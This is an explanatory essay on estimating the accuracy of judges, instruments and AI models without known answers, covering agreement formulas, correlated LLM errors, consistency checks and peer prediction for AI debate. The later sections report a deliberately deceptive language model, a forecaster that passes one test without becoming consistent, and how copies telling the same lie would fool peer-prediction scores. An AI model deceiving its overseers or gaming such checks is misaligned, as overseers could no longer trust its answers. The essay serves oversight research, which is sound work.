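| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
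|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

In the last row the two mercury thermometers differ by 6.5 degrees. Since a thing can have only one temperature at a time, at least one of them was wrong, and Regnault could know this without knowing the temperature. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other, and he decided to use nothing else above 100 degrees.

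But Granados Mateo (2026) points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the thermometers' agreement didn't show that they were right. If air expanded less and less as it got hotter, all air thermometers would read too low and still pass the test. The NYU notes add that several types of thermometer might each have passed while disagreeing with one another, and the test would then have given no reason to prefer one type over another.

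Agreement between instruments is better evidence of reliability when they work in different ways, because they are then less likely to make the same error. Granados Mateo gives the example of Claude Pouillet, who measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers. All gave roughly −40°C.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

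If we make some assumptions about the judges, we can estimate their accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose two judges answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each is right with probability *p*, and one judge's mistakes are independent of the other's, as in Condorcet's theorem. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

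A laboratory that saw 68% agreement could not tell from that figure alone whether *p* was 0.8 or 0.2. If *p* is 0.2, the sum is 0.04 + 0.64, which is also 0.68, so judges who are usually wrong agree just as often as judges who are usually right. To infer that *p* is 0.8, the laboratory has to assume that its judges are better than chance.

Two judges may also differ in accuracy, and one agreement rate can't give us two unknown numbers. A third judge solves this problem. For each pair, let *c* be twice their agreement rate minus one, so that *c* is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. If mistakes are independent, a little algebra shows that

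*c*₁₂ = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1),

and similarly for the other pairs. If we multiply *c*₁₂ by *c*₁₃ and divide by *c*₂₃, everything about judges 2 and 3 cancels out:

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃

Suppose the true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The laboratory doesn't know this, but it can observe the following:

| Judges | How often they agree | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
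| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

For judge 1, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2*p*₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and her accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1. If the laboratory can rule out 0.1, it can conclude that her accuracy is 0.9 without knowing any of the correct answers.

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method, which they applied to doctors' assessments of patients. It takes the most common assessment of each patient as a provisional answer and uses these answers to estimate how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the doctors who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use a pattern like the one in the three-judge formula to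 make the same kinds of estimates quickly for large numbers of classifiers (programs that sort items into classes).

Medical researchers have the same problem when no perfect test for a disease exists. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) adapts one of their solutions, which uses two imperfect tests in two populations. There are six unknowns: how often each test detects the disease, how often each clears a healthy person, and what share of each population is ill. Each population supplies three independent figures, such as the share of people who test positive on both tests, which makes six figures, just enough to solve for the six unknowns. The calculation works only if the disease is more common in one population and each test performs equally well in both. A laboratory could try this with two judges and two sets of questions, but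 it would have to assume that each judge is as good on one set as on the other.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) estimates the accuracy of programs from logical constraints as well as from how often the programs agree. For example, if one program says that an animal is a bird and another says that it is a fish, at least one is wrong. On four real data sets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy. The method doesn't use correct answers, but the researchers needed them to show that it works.

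### When judges make the same mistakes

All these estimates can fail badly if the judges share errors. Suppose that a fifth of the questions mislead all three judges from the example, and that on the rest the judges are as accurate as before and make independent mistakes.

| Judge | True accuracy without traps | True accuracy with traps | Estimate with traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 72% | 91% |
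| 2 | 80% | 64% | 85% |
| 3 | 70% | 56% | 78% |

The traps make every judge less accurate, but they raise every estimate, because the judges always agree when a trap has caught them all.

The formula can rate copies of a weaker judge above a better judge. Suppose judge 1 is right 90% of the time, while judges 2 and 3 are identical copies of a model that is right 80% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, so *c*₂₃ is 1, while *c*₁₂ and *c*₁₃ are both 0.48. The formula then gives an accuracy of 74% for judge 1 and 100% for each copy.

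With a fourth judge, different sets of three should give the same estimate of each judge's accuracy. If they don't, some of the judges are sharing errors. But if all the judges are equally accurate and tend to make the same errors, every set of three gives the same inflated estimate, so comparing the sets won't reveal the problem.

AI judges often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, finding independent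 judges will get harder as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern. When models failed a question about Colombian law, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. But a user without an answer key would not know which model was best, so she might still have reason to prefer the vote.

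*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four models from two companies on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them, and the models tended to be confident in the mistakes they shared. The sample is small, and the paper treats the result as exploratory. It warns that agreement between models from different companies is not itself evidence that they are right.

Agreement between two models is evidence that their answer is right, but much weaker evidence than it looks if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is right on 80% of questions with four options. Both are right on 75%, exactly one is right on 10%, and both are wrong on 15%. When both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' data. Out of 100 questions, they then agree on 84 and are right on 75 of those, so agreement raises our confidence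 in an answer from 80% to 89%. If their errors had been independent and random, it would have raised it to 98%. We can't calculate this difference without knowing how often the models are wrong together.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another. Mistakes the two models shared counted as correct, so the judging model overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were mistaken. A laboratory that used a weaker model as the answer key for AI debaters would therefore underrate its best debaters.

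### Consistency checks

Regnault's test compares several instruments on one question, but we can also compare one procedure's answers to several related questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose this for systems whose answers no human can grade. Their method needs questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows the answers. For example, a team can't be more likely to win the World Cup than to survive the group stage. If the system's answers break the relation, at least one of them is wrong.

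Researchers tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, rates positions consistently. Its ratings run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If White and Black swap positions, including whose turn it is, the player to move has the same prospects as before. Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 such swaps. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns also makes no difference to the game, but this changed the rating by more than 0.05 in a fifth of cases, and by more than 0.5 in about one case in a thousand. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chances at zero, so even a beginner can tell that at least one of these assessments must be badly wrong.

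Language models did worse. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast events that nobody could yet check, and counted the violations that exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then told the model to answer each question together with its opposite:

| Check | Original instructions | With the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question mustn't change the forecast | 12.5% | 17.3% |
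| Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction fixed most of the violations it targeted but didn't help with the others. The model seems to have learned to pass one test without acquiring a more consistent picture of the world. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether to grant suspects bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail but would have granted it to someone with a worse criminal record.

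#### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Consistency would be more useful if it also predicted accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with events whose outcomes were known by the time of the study. They measured inconsistency by the profit a gambler could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, and will buy or sell bets at those odds. The gambler sells it a one-dollar bet on each party for 60 cents. She collects $1.20, pays out at most one dollar, and keeps at least 20 cents whoever wins. (The measure they used is more elaborate, but it works on the same principle.)

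Forecasters with fewer violations tended to be more accurate, but this depended heavily on the check. The best check was whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. On questions from prediction markets, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Another check was whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Violations of that rule had a correlation with error of 0.60 on the same questions but −0.36 on questions drawn from the news, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

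Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and they attribute part of the correlation to better models being better at both tasks. A laboratory that used the correlation on questions nobody can check would have to assume that it holds there too. Every test with an answer key requires the same step from known to unknown questions.

It also fails to follow that making a forecaster more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted its own forecasts to remove inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the checks they had used to adjust it, but not reliably more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways of repairing the forecasts of GPT-5.1:

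| Repair | Change in violations | Change in forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model reads the reasoning behind related forecasts and revises them together | down 83–86% | down 9.3% |
| Move to the nearest set of consistent forecasts | down 100% | down 2.8% |
| Ask an untrained language model to revise them | down 100% | up 4.0% |

The last two methods both removed every violation that Yuan and colleagues measured, but one made the forecasts more accurate and the other less accurate. No consistency score could have revealed this difference. The first method was the most accurate, but Yuan and colleagues had trained its model partly on questions with known outcomes.

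Simple checks may also become less informative as models improve. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored very well on two such checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other. But contradictions easily reappear when different models answer different parts of a question. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), three models each estimated the probability of a different party result in the 2026 election for governor of New York. They gave 83%, 26% and 24%, which add up to 133%.

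#### What a consistent but wrong judge would score

These checks are easy to apply to AI debate. A laboratory can hold the same debate twice, swapping the debaters' sides the second time, or ask "Is this drug safe?" in one debate and "Is this drug unsafe?" in another. A judge who always sides with the last speaker will contradict herself when the laboratory changes the speaking order.

Suppose the laboratory holds debates on 100 claims and their negations, and the judge contradicts herself on 20 pairs. Each of those pairs contains exactly one wrong verdict, so at least 20 of her 200 verdicts are wrong. In each of the other 80 pairs, she is either right both times or wrong both times. Her accuracy is therefore between 10% and 90%. The test shows that she isn't 95% accurate, but it doesn't rule out that she is nearly always wrong.

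More varied checks would narrow this range. A judge who always chose the false answer would pass the test with opposite claims but fail others. If A is true and B is false, she would reject A and yet accept "A and B". But a judge with a coherent false theory can pass every check. In the debate about carbon dioxide, she might believe that plants and oceans will soon absorb all our emissions. She would then give three consistent but wrong answers: that the level in the air will stop rising, that it will not keep rising, and that it will be no higher in 2060 than in 2040.

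A procedure can also pass by giving uninformative answers. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question will never contradict herself about an event and its opposite. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives a similar example for questions with three possible labels: a system that assigns a probability of 1/3 to each label, and 2/3 to that label being wrong, satisfies every rule in the paper's tests.

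Fluri and colleagues accept that passing such tests does not show that a system is trustworthy. In chess, they found up to nine times more violations by searching for them deliberately than by sampling at random, so a low violation rate may just mean that the tester didn't look hard enough.

### Programs that check their own answers

In a few cases, related questions can confirm an answer as well as refute it. In 1989 the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan described how to check a program's answer to one question by running the same program on other questions. Their checker must almost always accept the answer if the program is right about everything, and must almost always reject a wrong answer, whatever the program outputs for the other questions.

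This resembles asking a witness whether he is honest, but it can work, as one of their examples shows. Suppose we have two diagrams of towns connected by roads, with no names and no fixed layout. A program claims that they show different networks, so that no rearrangement of the towns would turn one diagram into the other. We check it like this:

1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the two diagrams.
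2. Redraw the chosen diagram with its towns in random places.
3. Ask the program whether the new drawing shows the same network as the first diagram.
4. Reject the program's claim if it says "yes" when the coin chose the second diagram, or "no" when it chose the first.

If the networks really are different, a correct program passes every time. If they are the same, the new drawing contains no trace of which diagram it came from, so the program can only guess how the coin fell. Its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. (If the program claims instead that the networks are the same, we can use its answers to further questions to match the towns one by one, then check the matching ourselves.)

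As with Freivalds' test of a matrix product, we don't need to know beforehand whether the program's claim is true. Because we know how the coin fell and the program doesn't, the random redrawing gives us questions whose answers we know, and which the program can answer reliably only if its claim is true. This check is much stronger than a test for contradictions, because a program with a consistent but false account of the two networks would still have to guess how the coin fell.

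The method replaces the answer key with a proven relation between the original question and the disguised ones, and a coin flip that the program can't see. A laboratory could use a similar test if an AI system claimed that two batches of a drug differ chemically. The laboratory could relabel samples from both batches at random, measure them again, and ask the system to sort the new measurements by batch. If the system does far better than chance, the batches differ in some measurable way, though perhaps not in the way it claimed.

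For most questions that people want to debate, nobody knows how to make such disguises. We can't disguise a question about pension reform so that a debater no longer recognises it, but only someone with the right view of the reform could answer it. Swapping the debaters' sides doesn't disguise the question, because both debaters can see that it is the same one as before and can defend the same false answer.

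### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

The methods so far take the answers as given. Peer prediction is meant to improve them by paying people, or training AI systems, to be honest when nobody can check what they say. The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed one of the best-known versions, the "Bayesian truth serum", in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted.

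Imagine 100 people naming the capital of Australia:

| Answer | People who give it | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 60% | 76% |
| Canberra | 40% | 24% |

Canberra earns the higher score because it is more popular than people expected. Those who know the right answer also know that many people say Sydney, and they predict that. Those who say Sydney mostly haven't thought of Canberra. People also earn a reward for accurate predictions, so they have a reason to take the question about other people's answers seriously.

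Honest answers tend to score well because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. If you like a film, you will probably expect it to be more popular than someone who hated it would. You should therefore expect your true opinion to be more common than people predict on average, and so to score well. The argument assumes that everyone starts with the same view of how opinions are likely to be distributed, and that their views differ only because their experiences do. The method relies on this common starting point, which economists call a shared prior, instead of on known correct answers.

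The scores reward people for saying what they think, even if it is false. Prelec and his colleagues later adapted the idea to find correct answers by choosing the "surprisingly popular" one, which in the table is Canberra. According to MIT News, this method produced 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions that included state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and the prices of works of art. Unlike the agreement formula, it can select a minority's answer, so it can be right when most people make the same mistake.

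The rule also works only if people who are right expect disagreement and people who are wrong don't. Suppose that 10% of a population believes a conspiracy theory and everyone predicts that about 4% do. The theory is then surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it. A similar problem might arise with any technical question on which a small group of enthusiasts is larger than outsiders think. We know that the rule beats majority voting on questions about state capitals because researchers checked its answers against the correct ones.

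#### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. They don't ask the models to predict each other's answers. A separate model, which they call the expert, does this in three steps:

1. The expert estimates how likely model B is to give the answer that it actually gave.
2. The expert reads model A's answer to the same question and estimates again.
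3. Model A's score is the logarithm of the second estimate minus the logarithm of the first.

If A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 30% to 60%, A scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 15%, A scores −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of models and averages the scores. A vague answer scores close to zero because it doesn't help the expert predict anything.

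The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores, because it never has to decide who is right. Qiu and colleagues deliberately made a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) deceptive, then trained it with peer prediction, using an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters. The training restored most of the truthfulness the model had lost. Models that judged the answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it resisted deception better as the gap in size grew.

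This is one of the few results in which a large capability gap helps the overseer. Qiu and colleagues also prove that if all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. Without a shared prior, they show that honesty is still nearly the best strategy when there are many models and experts with sufficiently varied priors, drawn from the same population.

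However, an honest answer in this theory is whatever the model privately believes. If training has given all the models the same misconception about a drug, their honest answers will be wrong and will predict each other very well. Peer prediction therefore addresses lying but not shared mistakes like those Kim and colleagues found.

The proof also shows that no other equilibrium scores higher than honesty, but another could score the same. Suppose every model gives the opposite of its honest yes-or-no answer, and the experts have learned to expect this. The answers predict each other as well as before, so the scores don't change. The two judges raised the same problem, since they agreed as often at 20% accuracy as at 80%. An expert that has learned ordinary English would probably not go along with such a reversal, but that would be because of how people trained it, and the scores alone can't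 confirm it.

Qiu and colleagues' experiments, which used questions whose answers they knew, show that the method can work against some deceptive models. To use it on AI debaters, a laboratory would score what each copy says privately before the debate, because in the debate a copy may have to defend an answer it doesn't believe. The laboratory would also need models whose errors and motives differ. If all the models are copies that have learned to tell the same lie, each copy's answer predicts the others' answers very well, so the lie earns a high score.
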